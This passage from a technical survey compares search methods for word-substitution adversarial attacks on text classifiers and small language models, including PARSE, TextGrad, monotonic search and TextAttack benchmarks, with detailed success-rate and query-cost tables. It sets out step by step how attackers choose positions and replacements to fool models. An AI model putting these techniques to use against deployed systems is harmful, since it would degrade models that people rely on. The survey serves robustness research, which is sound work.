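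Step 1 is based on the Gauss–Southwell rule, which is used to minimise a function by adjusting one variable at a time. The rule picks the variable with the largest derivative, and for suitable smooth functions this is provably better than picking at random. The proof assumes continuous variables, so it doesn't cover replacing a word with one of its substitutes. The 63% guarantee doesn't apply either, because it assumes a search by measured gain.

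Step 2 deals with interactions directly. In the example, the attacker would test all eight combinations of the three words in one round and find the pair of words 1 and 3. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of words. Lei and colleagues allow up to 15 substitutes per word, which makes 16 options with the original, so five words could have 16^5 = 1,048,576 combinations. The attack is practical only if the similarity and grammar filters remove most of the substitutes.

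Lei and colleagues compared three searches on a convolutional network. Each search used the same substitutes and could change at most 20% of the words. The one-step method in the table chooses all its swaps from a single linear approximation of the classifier. The datasets are real and fake news articles, emails labelled as spam or not, and Yelp reviews.

| Dataset | Success, full greedy | Success, one-step | Success, gradient-guided | Time, full greedy | Time, one-step | Time, gradient-guided |
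|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% | 1.46 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Email | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Yelp | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The gradient-guided search took roughly a quarter of the time of full greedy search and succeeded more often. Its success rate was also higher when at most 5% of the words could be changed, for example 20.7% against 12.7% on Yelp. The one-step method was faster still but far less successful, so the linear approximation works poorly for choosing a whole set of swaps at once.

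Lei and colleagues partly explain the surprising result that a search over five positions beat one that tests them all. They left 5% dropout on while attacking the network, so its output varied randomly from run to run. This noise could hide the effect of one swap, but the combined effect of five was large enough to stand out. Some of the advantage may therefore come from changing several words at once when the network's output is noisy. The comparison also has no run with five randomly chosen words or with a gradient ranking fixed at the start, so it doesn't isolate the value of the gradient norm or of recomputing it.

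### Monotonic heuristic search

Yang and colleagues proposed a cheaper version of full greedy search for attackers who see the victim's probabilities but not its gradients. They fix the substitute for each word at the start and then search only over positions:

1. Run the victim on the text with each substitute of each word, changing one word at a time. For each word, keep the substitute that lowers the true label's probability most. If any of these texts already fools the victim, stop.
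2. Take the most damaging combination found in the last round, which is a single swap the first time.
3. Add each of the remaining chosen substitutes to it in turn, and run the victim on every resulting text.
4. Stop if one of them changes the answer. Otherwise return to step 2, up to a limit of 20 replacements.

In the example, the search changes word 1, tests words 2 and 3 alongside it, and succeeds with word 3. The search is called monotonic because the combination only grows. It never undoes an early choice, so it would miss words 2 and 3 if they were the only successful pair. It also keeps a substitute that it chose in the original context, even if another has since become better.

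Each new round takes about one query per remaining word, compared with T per word in full greedy search. For a 20-word review with five substitutes per word, an attack that changes three words takes at most 1 + 100 + 19 + 18 = 138 queries. PWWS would take 123, because it uses 20 queries to compute masking scores at the start and then one for each further swap. The gap is wider for longer texts. In a 227-word review, the average length in Yang and colleagues' IMDB data, each extra round can take over 200 queries, while PWWS still needs one.

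Yang and colleagues compared the search with two fixed orders for replacing words, one based on the masking score alone and the other used by PWWS. All three methods used WordNet synonyms and the limit of 20 replacements. Yahoo! Answers, the last dataset in the table, contains questions on ten topics.

| Dataset and victim | Success, masking order | Success, PWWS | Success, monotonic search | Words changed, masking order | Words changed, PWWS | Words changed, monotonic search |
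|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 38.85% | 90.56% | 95.58% | 16.15 | 5.87 | 4.50 |
| AG News, CNN | 77.98% | 81.98% | 85.76% | 9.51 | 6.03 | 4.82 |
| AG News, LSTM | 74.73% | 76.81% | 81.07% | 10.12 | 7.72 | 5.97 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 66.82% | 68.23% | 70.27% | 3.95 | 3.15 | 2.78 |

Across all seven pairs of dataset and victim tested, monotonic search succeeded 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points more often than PWWS and changed 7% to 23% fewer words. This is fairly direct evidence that revising the order helps, since PWWS also measures the effect of every synonym. The masking-score weight in PWWS barely affects its order, so it probably explains only a small part of the gap.

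The much larger gap between PWWS and the masking order on IMDB has a different cause. Both orders are fixed, but only the PWWS order depends on how much the synonyms can change the model's output. When Yang and colleagues ran their search with one randomly chosen synonym per word, it beat the masking order on IMDB and AG News, for instance by 81.13% to 38.85% against the CNN on IMDB, but did worse on Yahoo! Answers.

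Their full attack adds substitutes from HowNet and replaces some pairs of neighbouring words as a unit. This lets it change "Olympic Games" to "Olympiad" and keeps it from changing "high school" to "tall school". Against the CNN on AG News, the full attack took 2.87 hours, compared with 1.05 hours for PWWS, partly because it had more substitutes to test. HowNet improved the success rate more than the search did. Against the CNN on Yahoo! Answers, switching from PWWS to monotonic search raised the rate by 2 percentage points, and adding HowNet raised it by another 20.

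An attacker with access to gradients could run such a search with less computation, because one backward pass scores every position that monotonic search would otherwise test one by one. Xinghao Yang and Weifeng Liu, who worked on monotonic search, also wrote *Adaptive Gradient-based Word Saliency for adversarial text attacks* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) with three colleagues, published in Neurocomputing.

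### Beam search and PARSE

Beam search, which HotFlip uses with estimated effects, can guard against a bad first choice. With a beam width of 2, the attacker in the example keeps the text with word 1 changed and the text with word 2 changed. In the next round, the attacker changes a second word in each, testing all three pairs, including words 2 and 3. The search then keeps the best two new texts and repeats the step. If the attacker measures every effect instead of estimating it, a beam of width b takes up to b times as many queries as full greedy search.

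PARSE, by Zhan and colleagues, limits this cost by using the beam only where the ranking is uncertain:

1. Rank the words by an importance score, delete the lowest-ranked word, and rank the others again.
2. Treat each word that keeps its rank as a group of its own. Join unstable words that stand next to each other in the ranking into one group.
3. Visit the groups in order of their average rank. For a single stable word, look for the most damaging substitute. For a group of unstable words, look for the most damaging combination of substitutes and make all the swaps at once.
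4. After each group, keep the w most damaging texts, where w is the beam width. Stop when one of them fools the victim.

In Zhan and colleagues' illustration, the review is "This is a wonderful movie full of grace and hope." The word "wonderful" is stable and forms the first group, while "grace" and "hope" form the second. PARSE tests replacements for "grace" and "hope" together, such as "elegance" and "desire", without deciding which of the two words matters more. The groups don't change during the attack, so PARSE accounts for uncertainty in the initial ranking but doesn't revise that ranking as the text changes.

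Scoring the words twice takes about two queries per word. The joint search could need far more, since ten words with five substitutes each have almost ten million combinations, even without counting those that leave some words unchanged. PARSE used only a few hundred queries per text, so it must try only some of the combinations for large groups. Changing a whole group at once may also alter more words than necessary.

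Zhan and colleagues tested the search methods by attacking a convolutional network on 500 Yelp reviews. Every method used HowNet substitutes and the same constraints.

| Search | Success rate | Queries per text | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking by deletion | 91.64% | 234 | 1,289 |
| Fixed ranking by masking | 91.79% | 221 | 1,325 |
| PARSE, width 1 | 93.23% | 378 | 1,568 |
| PARSE, width 4 | 94.14% | 620 | 4,670 |
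| PARSE, width 8 | 96.80% | 1,065 | 5,665 |
| Full greedy | 96.38% | 3,327 | 27,494 |
| Beam, width 4 | 96.99% | 10,159 | 85,087 |
| Beam, width 8 | 97.84% | 18,327 | 211,400 |

With a beam width of 8, PARSE matched full greedy search using about a third of the queries. It gained 5 percentage points over the deletion ranking but used more than four times as many queries. At width 1, where the beam has no effect, grouping the words gained about 1.6 points and used 62% more queries. Most of the improvement came with the wider beam. A fixed ranking combined with a beam might have gained much of it too, but the comparison didn't include that combination.

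Full beam search with a width of 8 used more than five times as many queries as full greedy search but raised the success rate by only 1.5 points. When a source such as HowNet offers many replacements and a review has more than a hundred positions, a search that makes a poor early choice can usually still succeed through other substitutions.

### Choosing positions by sampling

A search can also make random changes and occasionally accept one that makes the attack worse. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, build such an attack from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a large set of options by random steps. They criticise fixed saliency rankings because an attacker using one tests only combinations of top-ranked words and usually has to set the number of changes in advance.

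Their attack first computes word saliency. It then samples three things together: how many words to change, which words, and what to put in their places. The saliency scores guide the choice of words. A quality score f rewards texts that do more damage and stay close to the original in meaning. If the current text is z and the proposed one is z′, the attack accepts the proposal with probability

min{1, [f(z′) q(z | z′)] / [f(z) q(z′ | z)]}

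where q(z′ | z) is the probability of proposing z′ from z. Suppose z′ has half the quality of z and the step back is as likely as the step forward. The attack then accepts z′ half the time. It can therefore abandon a word that looked good at first, which monotonic search can't do.

The q terms correct for any bias in the proposals. If the saliency scores make the step from z to z′ three times as likely as the step back, the formula divides the ratio by three. The sampler tries a word with a high saliency score sooner and more often, but in the long run the quality score alone determines how much time the sampler spends on each text.

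A second procedure makes the changes less noticeable. It proposes restoring some of the original words, then tries other substitutes at the positions that remain changed, and accepts or rejects each proposal by a similar rule.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the sentence "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". PWWS replaces "not", "movie" and "hate", the three words with the highest saliency, but the classifier still rates the sentence as negative. The new attack succeeds by changing only "because" to "as". "Because" has a saliency of −0.1, which ranks eighth among the ten words, and the basic loop would discard it anyway as a stop word. The PWWS changes also preserve the meaning less well, producing "I do really like this photo because I dislike thrillers".

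Ni and colleagues report that the combined method outperforms earlier attacks in success, similarity and fluency. Sampling can require many runs of the victim model, because the attacker has to run it on each proposed text to judge the text's quality, and many proposals are rejected. Ni and colleagues note that an earlier sampling attack used the victim's gradients to score possible replacement words and performed better than a version without gradients.

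Like many label-only attacks, TextHacker starts from random changes that fool the victim and then tries to undo or alter them. It uses the outcomes to keep a running estimate of each word's importance, and chooses the next positions from that estimate. In the three-word example, the attacker starts with all three words changed. Restoring word 2 leaves an effect of 1.1 and the answer stays wrong, so the change to word 2 isn't needed. Restoring word 3 instead leaves an effect of 0.7 and the answer becomes right again, which marks word 3 as important.

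Each test takes one query, and the search needs no separate ranking step. The early estimates are rough because each query returns only a label and several words may have changed at once. *PivotAttack* (2026), a more recent label-only attack, organises its search around what it calls pivot words.

### Making the position a variable

*TEXTGRAD* makes the choice of positions part of a single optimisation problem. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) modelled the attack on projected gradient descent, the standard method for testing image classifiers. In that method, the attacker repeatedly follows the gradient and then moves the image back within the allowed amount of change.

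For each position i, a variable zᵢ is 1 if the attack changes the token there and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of all the zᵢ may not exceed k, the number of changes allowed. A second set of variables, uᵢⱼ, is 1 for the chosen substitute j at position i and 0 for the others. Gradient descent can't work with variables that are only ever 0 or 1, so TextGrad lets them take any value in between and treats these values as probabilities. It then repeats the following steps 20 times:

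1. Draw 20 versions of the text. In each one, change position i with probability zᵢ and pick its substitute according to the uᵢⱼ.
2. Run the victim forward and backward on each version to find how the attack loss reacts to every z and u, and average the results.
3. Move z and u a step in the direction that lowers the attack loss.
4. Return the values to the allowed range. If the zᵢ add up to more than k, subtract the same amount from each, cutting off any value below 0 or above 1.

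With k = 2, for example, a step might produce z = (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), which sums to 2.4. Subtracting 0.133 from each value gives about (0.77, 0.67, 0.57), which sums to 2. The limit now holds on average, but independent draws would still change all three positions about 29% of the time, so an implementation has to check the limit on the finished text.

The gradient for zᵢ is closely related to HotFlip's pair score. Suppose the embedding at position i is a mixture, (1 − zᵢ) × old + zᵢ × new. By the chain rule, the loss changes with zᵢ at a rate of g · (new − old), which is the pair score for that swap. HotFlip computes this score on one text at a time, while TextGrad averages it over 20 texts with different sets of other changes, so a position gets a high probability if changing it helps in many combinations. In the three-word example, z₃ would rise in the versions where word 1 has also changed,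 and z₂ would gain little there. Since the probabilities can fall again, the search can also drop a position that had a high probability earlier.

The attack loss is the true class's lead over the strongest other class in the victim's raw scores. (Hou and colleagues use the class that the victim originally predicted.) The loss stays at zero once the victim misclassifies the text. A second term, which penalises substitutes to which a masked language model assigns low probability in context, then guides the search towards more fluent text. After the last step, TextGrad draws 20 texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the victim. If none does, it restarts from other values, up to ten times.

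One run takes 20 × 20 = 400 forward and 400 backward passes, about as much computation as 1,200 forward passes, while a single gradient ranking takes about as much as three. The victim model can process the 20 versions together, so the difference in time is smaller. On SST-2, a set of film review sentences, an attack on BERT took an average of 3.65 seconds with TextGrad and 1.03 with TextFooler.

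For a fair comparison, Hou and colleagues combined TextGrad's substitutes with a fixed word ranking. They also removed two components of TextGrad in turn. The table gives success rates against BERT when the attack may change up to 25% of the text. RTE, like MNLI, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Fixed ranking | TextGrad | TextGrad without restarts | TextGrad without restarts or sampling |
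|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.79% | 93.51% | 90.27% | 78.30% |
| MNLI | 88.17% | 94.08% | 91.90% | 85.44% |
| RTE | 60.67% | 71.91% | 67.42% | 58.99% |
| QNLI | 67.95% | 70.48% | 65.26% | 55.05% |
| AG News | 60.35% | 74.51% | 68.87% | 54.23% |

TextGrad beat the fixed ranking on all five datasets, and also against two other victim models, by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. But without restarts and sampling, it did worse than the fixed ranking every time (last column), so the joint optimisation is no improvement by itself. Averaging over many changed texts seems essential, which fits the view that a gradient taken at one text is a poor guide to combinations of swaps.

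Hou and colleagues didn't test a version of TextGrad that optimises only the replacements and takes the positions from a ranking. Their results therefore support the method as a whole but don't show how much the position variables contribute.

When the attack could change only 5% of the words in an SST-2 sentence, TextGrad succeeded on 31.56% of the texts and the fixed ranking on 18.04%. In a 20-word sentence, 5% is a single word, so interactions between changes can't explain the gap. The reason may be that the fixed ranking allows only its top word to be changed, while TextGrad can choose any position where some substitute does more damage. At a limit of 30%, the rates were 95.81% for TextGrad and 90.07% for the fixed ranking. HotFlip, with the same substitutes, reached only 56.07% at the 25% limit, which suggests that a search over positions and replacements needs more than first-order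 estimates from one text at a time.

Many of these successes would not count as adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the changes also led human readers to a different label. Hou and colleagues showed four people 100 SST-2 sentences that TextGrad had altered to fool the classifier, and asked whether each was positive or negative. On average, the annotators gave the original label to 43.5% of them. The figure was 39.75% for BAE, an attack that takes its substitutes from a masked language model and follows a fixed ranking.

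## Gradient ranking measured against random order, word testing and greedy search

The cleanest way to judge a word ranking is to run the same attack several times and change only the order in which it visits the words, but few papers do this. New search methods usually come with new substitutes or constraints, so *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, by the developers of the TextAttack library, advises against directly comparing the library's ready-made attacks.

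### Ten searches with the same substitutes

Yoo and colleagues tested ten search methods with the same substitutes and constraints. They set up three search spaces, one for each source of substitutes: counter-fitted neighbours, HowNet and WordNet. A substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and a counter-fitted neighbour also had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to it. The whole text had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original. For counter-fitted neighbours and HowNet, they measured this with BERTScore, which compares two texts through BERT's token vectors. For WordNet, they used a sentence encoder. No attack could change a stop word or change the same word twice.

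Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp, Movie Reviews and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and Movie Reviews. They used three search spaces for each pair of model and dataset, for a total of 15 settings. They attacked 500 texts from Movie Reviews and 1,000 from each of the other datasets.

Five of the ten searches use the basic loop but visit the words in different orders: at random, or by gradient norm, masking score, deletion score or PWWS score. All five pick the most damaging substitute at each position, so any difference in success comes from the order. The table shows success rates against BERT in four of the settings, with the average number of queries in brackets.

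| Search | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | Movie Reviews, HowNet | SNLI, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) | 48.8% (49) | 82.6% (30) |
| Gradient | 77.6% (189) | 53.7% (94) | 56.6% (46) | 68.4% (25) |
| Masking | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) | 53.6% (58) | 85.1% (47) |
| Deletion | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) | 53.6% (59) | 84.8% (47) |
| PWWS | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) | 73.6% (205) | 86.9% (116) |
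| Full greedy | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) | 78.6% (214) | 87.3% (77) |

On Yelp with HowNet, gradient order succeeds more often than random order and uses about a third fewer queries, but masking succeeds on a further 14.7% of the reviews. With WordNet, gradient order and random order perform almost equally.

The gradient order beats random order in 12 of the 15 settings, ties in one and loses in two. Its median lead is 1.0 percentage point, a difference that chance alone could produce with 500 or 1,000 texts per setting. The three leads of more than 5 points all come from HowNet.

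Gradient ranking also had its worst result with HowNet, where it did 14.2 points worse than random order on SNLI. That gap is far too large to be chance, and Yoo and colleagues don't explain it. A gradient ranking ignores the substitutes, so the attack should visit the words of an SNLI pair in the same order whichever replacement source it uses. With counter-fitted neighbours and with WordNet, that order did slightly better than random (by 0.5 and 0.7 points). So the loss comes from how the ranking combines with HowNet's substitutes, unless something went wrong in that run.

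Yoo and colleagues conclude that masking and deletion perform as well as the gradient ranking or better in 12 of the 15 settings. Their success rates support this for masking, which beat the gradient ranking in ten settings and tied with it in two. Deletion matched or beat the gradient ranking in only nine settings, though it fell short by 0.3 points or less in several of the others. The gradient ranking beat both methods by 2 to 3 points on Movie Reviews with BERT in two of the three search spaces.

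These results don't fit Jin and colleagues' remark that choosing important words is trivial for an attacker with gradients. An attacker who can see the model's weights would often have done better by masking the words one at a time than by using gradients.

Masking beats random order in every setting, by an average of 9.4 points with HowNet but only 1.6 with counter-fitted neighbours and 1.2 with WordNet. The similarity limit may explain why order matters so much with HowNet, whose substitutes are looser, so each wasted swap probably uses up more of the limit. Close neighbours use up less of it, so the attack can work through more of the text in any order. This explanation is harder to apply to WordNet because its search space has a different similarity check.

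### What the rankings cost

The gradient ranking's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer queries. Against BERT on Yelp with counter-fitted neighbours, the gradient and masking attacks both succeeded on 33.2% of the reviews, but the gradient attack needed 55 queries and the masking attack needed 187. The difference of 132 is roughly the number of words in a review, because masking queries the model once per word to rank them. Random order needed 61 queries and succeeded on 29.9%.

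Elsewhere the query counts are harder to compare, because Yoo and colleagues average them over successful attacks only. A failed attack uses many queries, since it tries the allowed substitutes at one position after another until none are left. A ranking that fails on difficult texts therefore leaves its highest counts out of the average. On Yelp with HowNet, gradients average 189 queries over the 77.6% of reviews where the attack succeeded, and masking averages 344 over 92.3%. Part of that gap in queries probably comes from harder reviews on which only masking succeeded.

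Yoo and colleagues also measured success under a limit on queries per text. Gradient and random order did best at the smallest limits, where masking and deletion were still using queries to rank the words. At all larger limits, masking and deletion did better than random order.

On very short texts, ranking words by testing them can take more queries than trying every replacement. With counter-fitted neighbours on SNLI, full greedy search took 7 queries per successful attack and had a 19.8% success rate, while masking took 22 queries and had a 19.3% success rate. Gradient ranking took 5 queries and had an 18.8% success rate. Full greedy search needs few queries there because few replacements pass the constraints.

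The number of queries full greedy search needs rises steeply with text length. On Yelp with HowNet, it used more than ten times as many queries as masking and raised the success rate by 0.9 points. It gained far more per query on Movie Reviews with HowNet, where it used 214 queries and its success rate was 22 points above the gradient ranking's and 25 above masking's. PWWS came within 5 points of greedy search there with one fixed ranking, probably because both searches measure the effect of each substitute.

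The more elaborate searches add less. A beam of width 8 succeeded on 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points more texts than full greedy search, but on Yelp it took more than five times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy search does so well. If so, the interactions between changes that motivate adaptive search do little to reduce a greedy attacker's success in practice. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of changed texts, succeeded on 89.3% of Yelp reviews with HowNet after 11,015 queries, while masking had a higher success rate with only 344 queries.

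They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and the basic loop with a word ranking for longer texts or when time is limited. When the number of queries doesn't matter, they also recommend particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of changed texts towards the best ones found so far. It reached 96.6% on Yelp with HowNet, at 62,346 queries per success.

### How many words each order changes

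A poor order can still succeed by changing more of the text, and success rates don't record that. Yoo and colleagues therefore also compared the changes made to texts that all the searches had broken. Against BERT on Yelp with HowNet, the average shares of words changed were:

| Search | Words changed |
|---|---|
| Random order | 7.46% |
| Gradient | 5.58% |
| Masking | 4.73% |
| PWWS | 3.11% |
| Full greedy | 2.52% |

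In a 152-word review, these shares amount to about 11 words for random order, 8 for gradients and 4 for greedy search. If greedy search's improvement over random order is what an attacker can gain by choosing positions well, the gradient ranking achieves 38% of that gain, masking 55% and PWWS 88%.

On texts that every search attacked successfully, the gradient order changed fewer words than random order in all nine settings with BERT. This was true even on SNLI with HowNet (5.9% of words against 6.2%), where the gradient order had succeeded much less often. Gradients therefore carry information about which words to change, at least on these texts, which are the easier ones. Masking and gradients changed similar shares of words. On Movie Reviews with counter-fitted neighbours, for example, the gradient order changed 8.6% and masking changed 9.4%.

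### Removing the constraints

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) questioned whether benchmarks of this kind can separate good searches from bad ones. They had built a search that estimates gradients from queries to improve on the benchmark, but it barely helped. They then repeated the experiment on BERT with counter-fitted neighbours, once with Yoo and colleagues' constraints and once with none. They compared masking with random order but did not test a ranking by the model's true gradients. The table shows their results on Movie Reviews.

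| Search | Success with constraints | Success without | Queries without | Words changed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 16.8% | 99.6% | 173 | 20.2% |
| Masking | 17.8% | 99.6% | 154 | 16.6% |
| PWWS | 18.6% | 99.6% | 894 | 10.0% |
| Full greedy | 20.6% | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |

Without constraints, an attack using any order fools the model on nearly every text, so the benefit of a ranking is that fewer words need changing. In a 20-word sentence, random order changes about 4 words, masking a little over 3, and greedy search fewer than 2. Masking also needs fewer queries in total than random order, even counting those used for ranking.

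With constraints, the order hardly matters because few words have allowed substitutes. Berger and colleagues counted the neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for each of the 65,713 words in the counter-fitted vectors. The average was 0.72. Words with at least one such neighbour had 2.63 on average, so only about 27% of the vocabulary had any. The part-of-speech and BERTScore checks then remove some of these neighbours. If the attacker can change only three or four words in a sentence, a search can try them in any order.

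Berger and colleagues went further with an attack that shuffles the positions and also draws each replacement at random, keeping it only if it helps. With constraints, it succeeded on 11.5% of Movie Reviews texts with about 5 queries each. Repeated passes through the text raised this to 17.3%, about the same as masking, with half as many queries as masking. Without constraints, the repeated version succeeded on 98.7% of the texts with 16 queries, but it changed 37.5% of the words.

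They conclude that the benchmark's constraints are too strict, and its victim models too easy to fool, for research on search methods. This objection applies mainly to counter-fitted neighbours, the only source of replacement words they tested. Using HowNet, Yoo and colleagues found a 20-point gap between masking and random order on Yelp, so their benchmark can show a difference when the attacker has more replacements to choose from.

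### Why TextFooler's test gave a different answer

An earlier experiment by Jin and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They ran TextFooler against BERT twice, choosing words first by TextFooler's usual deletion ranking and then at random, and changed the same share of words both times.

| Dataset | Words changed | Original accuracy | Accuracy after attack, deletion ranking | Accuracy after attack, random words |
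|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG News | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

Random selection left the model's accuracy 55 to 68 points higher, though Jin and colleagues describe the gap more cautiously, as over 45 points. The attack's success rate on Movie Reviews fell from 86.6% to 20.6%. In the benchmarks, however, random order was never more than 20 points below masking and was often within one or two.

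The main reason is the stopping rule. TextFooler's test fixed the share of changed words, which allows about three changes in a 20-word sentence. If the answer flips only when one particular word changes, three words drawn at random include that word 15% of the time. In the benchmarks, random order continues until the answer changes or no allowed change is left. Without a similarity limit, it therefore always reaches that word and succeeds, on average after going through half the sentence, but it may have changed several other words by then.

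Fixing the share of changed words measures how much damage an order does within a given number of edits. If the attack can instead keep changing words, the test measures whether it can fool the model at all, and a bad order leads to more changed words. An adversarial example is supposed to be a slight change, so the first measurement is closer to what an attacker usually cares about. A benchmark that reports only success rates will make random order look better than it is.

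Still, TextFooler's test probably exaggerates the value of a ranking. The 16.7% is an average over attacks that stopped as soon as they succeeded, so the ranked attack could change one word in an easy sentence and six in a hard one. The random version couldn't adjust in this way if it changed the same share of every text, but Jin and colleagues don't say how they matched the shares.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, ran a test that falls between the two designs. Their attack ranks words by masking score and tries only a certain percentage of them, starting from the top. They compared this order with random order and with the reverse order, which starts with the least important words. The victim was BERT on MNLI, with an original accuracy of 85.1%.

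| Order | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% | 0.68 |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% | 0.60 |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% | 0.60 |

The reverse order did worse than random order, so the masking score helps identify the least useful words to change as well as the most useful. But even the reverse order succeeded on 68% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly, compared with 91% for the proper order. The attack changed only the second sentence of each pair, which averages 11 words, so most successes needed one or two replacements, and many positions in the sentence would work.

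Two papers from 2021 also found that removing the ranking weakens the attack. *Breaking BERT* (2021) covers attacks on named entity recognition, which means labelling the names of people, places and organisations in a text. On a standard set of news texts, the rate of full success fell from 37.3% to 9.5% without the ranking. The share of words changed also fell, from 13.8% to 6.9%, probably because the unranked attack succeeded only on the easiest texts, which need few changes, rather than because it chose words better. The success rate without the ranking also varied widely, by 4.3 percentage points either way.

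The attack in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) normally ranks words using attention and locality-sensitive hashing, a technique for grouping similar inputs. When random order replaced this ranking in attacks on BERT, the attack used fewer queries but produced worse adversarial examples and became ineffective.

These last four tests show that changing words in a good order helps when edits are limited. None of them used a gradient ranking, so they don't show whether gradients provide such an order.

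### Gradients and random order in earlier attacks

Several papers from 2018 compared gradient ranking directly with random order or word testing. The attacked models were small networks trained from scratch, and most of the attacks used misspellings or unrelated words instead of synonyms.

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug, which misspells the highest-scoring words. They tested random selection, gradient size and four scores of their own on eight datasets, with up to 30 single-character edits per text. Their scores include the masking score and the tail score, which compares the model's output on the text from a given word onward with its output on the text after that word. The table shows the average fall in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy.

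| Score | LSTM reading words | CNN reading characters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Masking | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |

Gradients did better than random selection but far worse than masking, and Gao and colleagues suggest that the gradient is not a good measure of importance. However, their test favours masking. The LSTM normally reads a misspelt word as the unknown-word token, and the masking score measures the effect of that same replacement, so it matches the damage done by the first edit. The gradient only estimates this effect from the slope at the original word, even though the replacement is a large change to the input. In the character-level network, where an edit swaps one character for another, the gap between the two scores is smaller, and gradients did better than masking on a set of spam emails (27.8% against 20.1%).

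Gao and colleagues report inconsistent figures for gradients on AG News. They give the LSTM's accuracy as falling from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative decrease of 46%, but list the decrease as 10.13%. If the accuracies are right, the average decrease for gradients is about 21% instead of 16.5%. That is still a third of the masking figure.

The random baseline on the same dataset is also surprisingly weak. The texts average about 41 words, so 30 random misspellings should change about three-quarters of the words, yet accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.3%. This may be because many of the random positions held padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. If so, the comparison understates the effect of random misspellings.

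In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) reported an even larger gap between gradient ranking and random selection. Their white-box attack ranks words by the derivative of the true class's probability, then chooses the most damaging of five edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar-looking character, or replacing the word with a neighbour. Against three models on Movie Reviews and IMDB, it succeeded on 80.2% to 95.2% of texts, while changing a random 10% of the words succeeded on 0.8% to 2.7%.

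On IMDB, the gradient attack did this by changing only 4.2% to 6.9% of the words, so random selection failed even with more edits. But the comparison may not isolate the ranking. Li and colleagues don't say whether the random attack also picked the most damaging of the five edits. If it picked them at random too, the gap reflects the choice of edit as well as the choice of word. As in TextFooler's test, the random attack also stopped at a fixed share of the words. Li and colleagues used the deletion score only in their black-box attack, on other models, so the results don't show whether gradients chose better words than deletion would have.

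The best-controlled comparison from that year is in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Two of its baselines blank out a fixed number of words and differ only in how they choose them. One picks the words with the largest L1 gradient norms, and the other picks the words that lower the predicted probability most when blanked out individually. Yang and colleagues rate the gradient method medium in success and high in efficiency, and the word-by-word method high in success and low in efficiency. Yoo and colleagues found much the same trade-off two years later, although a human reader would not accept blanked-out text as an adversarial example.

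Another baseline replaces randomly chosen words by much the same method as Papernot and colleagues used, and Yang and colleagues rate its success as low. They also ran it with the words chosen by gradient norm. On Yahoo! Answers with an LSTM, this version beat their own Gumbel Attack, which trains a network to pick both the words to change and their replacements.

The Greedy Attack had the highest success rate of all the methods on all three datasets. It uses masking to choose which words to change, then tests replacements from the 500 most frequent words without checking whether they preserve the meaning. In one film description, it replaced "subtle" with "worst". Part of its lead over the gradient baselines therefore comes from testing replacements and being free to change the meaning.

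### Larger and more recent models

The models attacked in these comparisons are now outdated. The largest was BERT, and attacking a classifier of that kind is quite different from attacking a current language model. Recent experiments with larger models use gradients differently and mostly don't examine the order in which words are changed.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, attacked six generative models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families to make them worse at predicting encyclopaedia text. The largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters. At each randomly chosen position, the attack used HotFlip's estimate to shortlist 50 tokens, ran the model on each and kept the most damaging one if it raised the loss. As a control, they put one random token at each position the attack had changed. The table shows the loss per token, which was 3.92 for GPT-2 on clean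 text.

| Model | 5% of positions, gradient | 5%, random token | 30% of positions, gradient | 30%, random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

The gradient-guided tokens did more damage in all six models and at both rates. Both versions chose positions at random, so the experiment measures only the choice of replacement, not whether a gradient ranking would have found better positions.

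The gradient deserves less credit than the table suggests, because the attack tests 50 tokens at each position and the control tests none. Some of the gap between them therefore comes from testing. Chan and colleagues varied the number of tokens tested on GPT-2 at the 30% rate. With only the top-rated token, the loss was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens, and with 100 tokens it was 11.65. Most of the increase over random tokens depended on running the model on many candidates. A control that tested 50 random tokens and kept the best would show how much the gradient adds.

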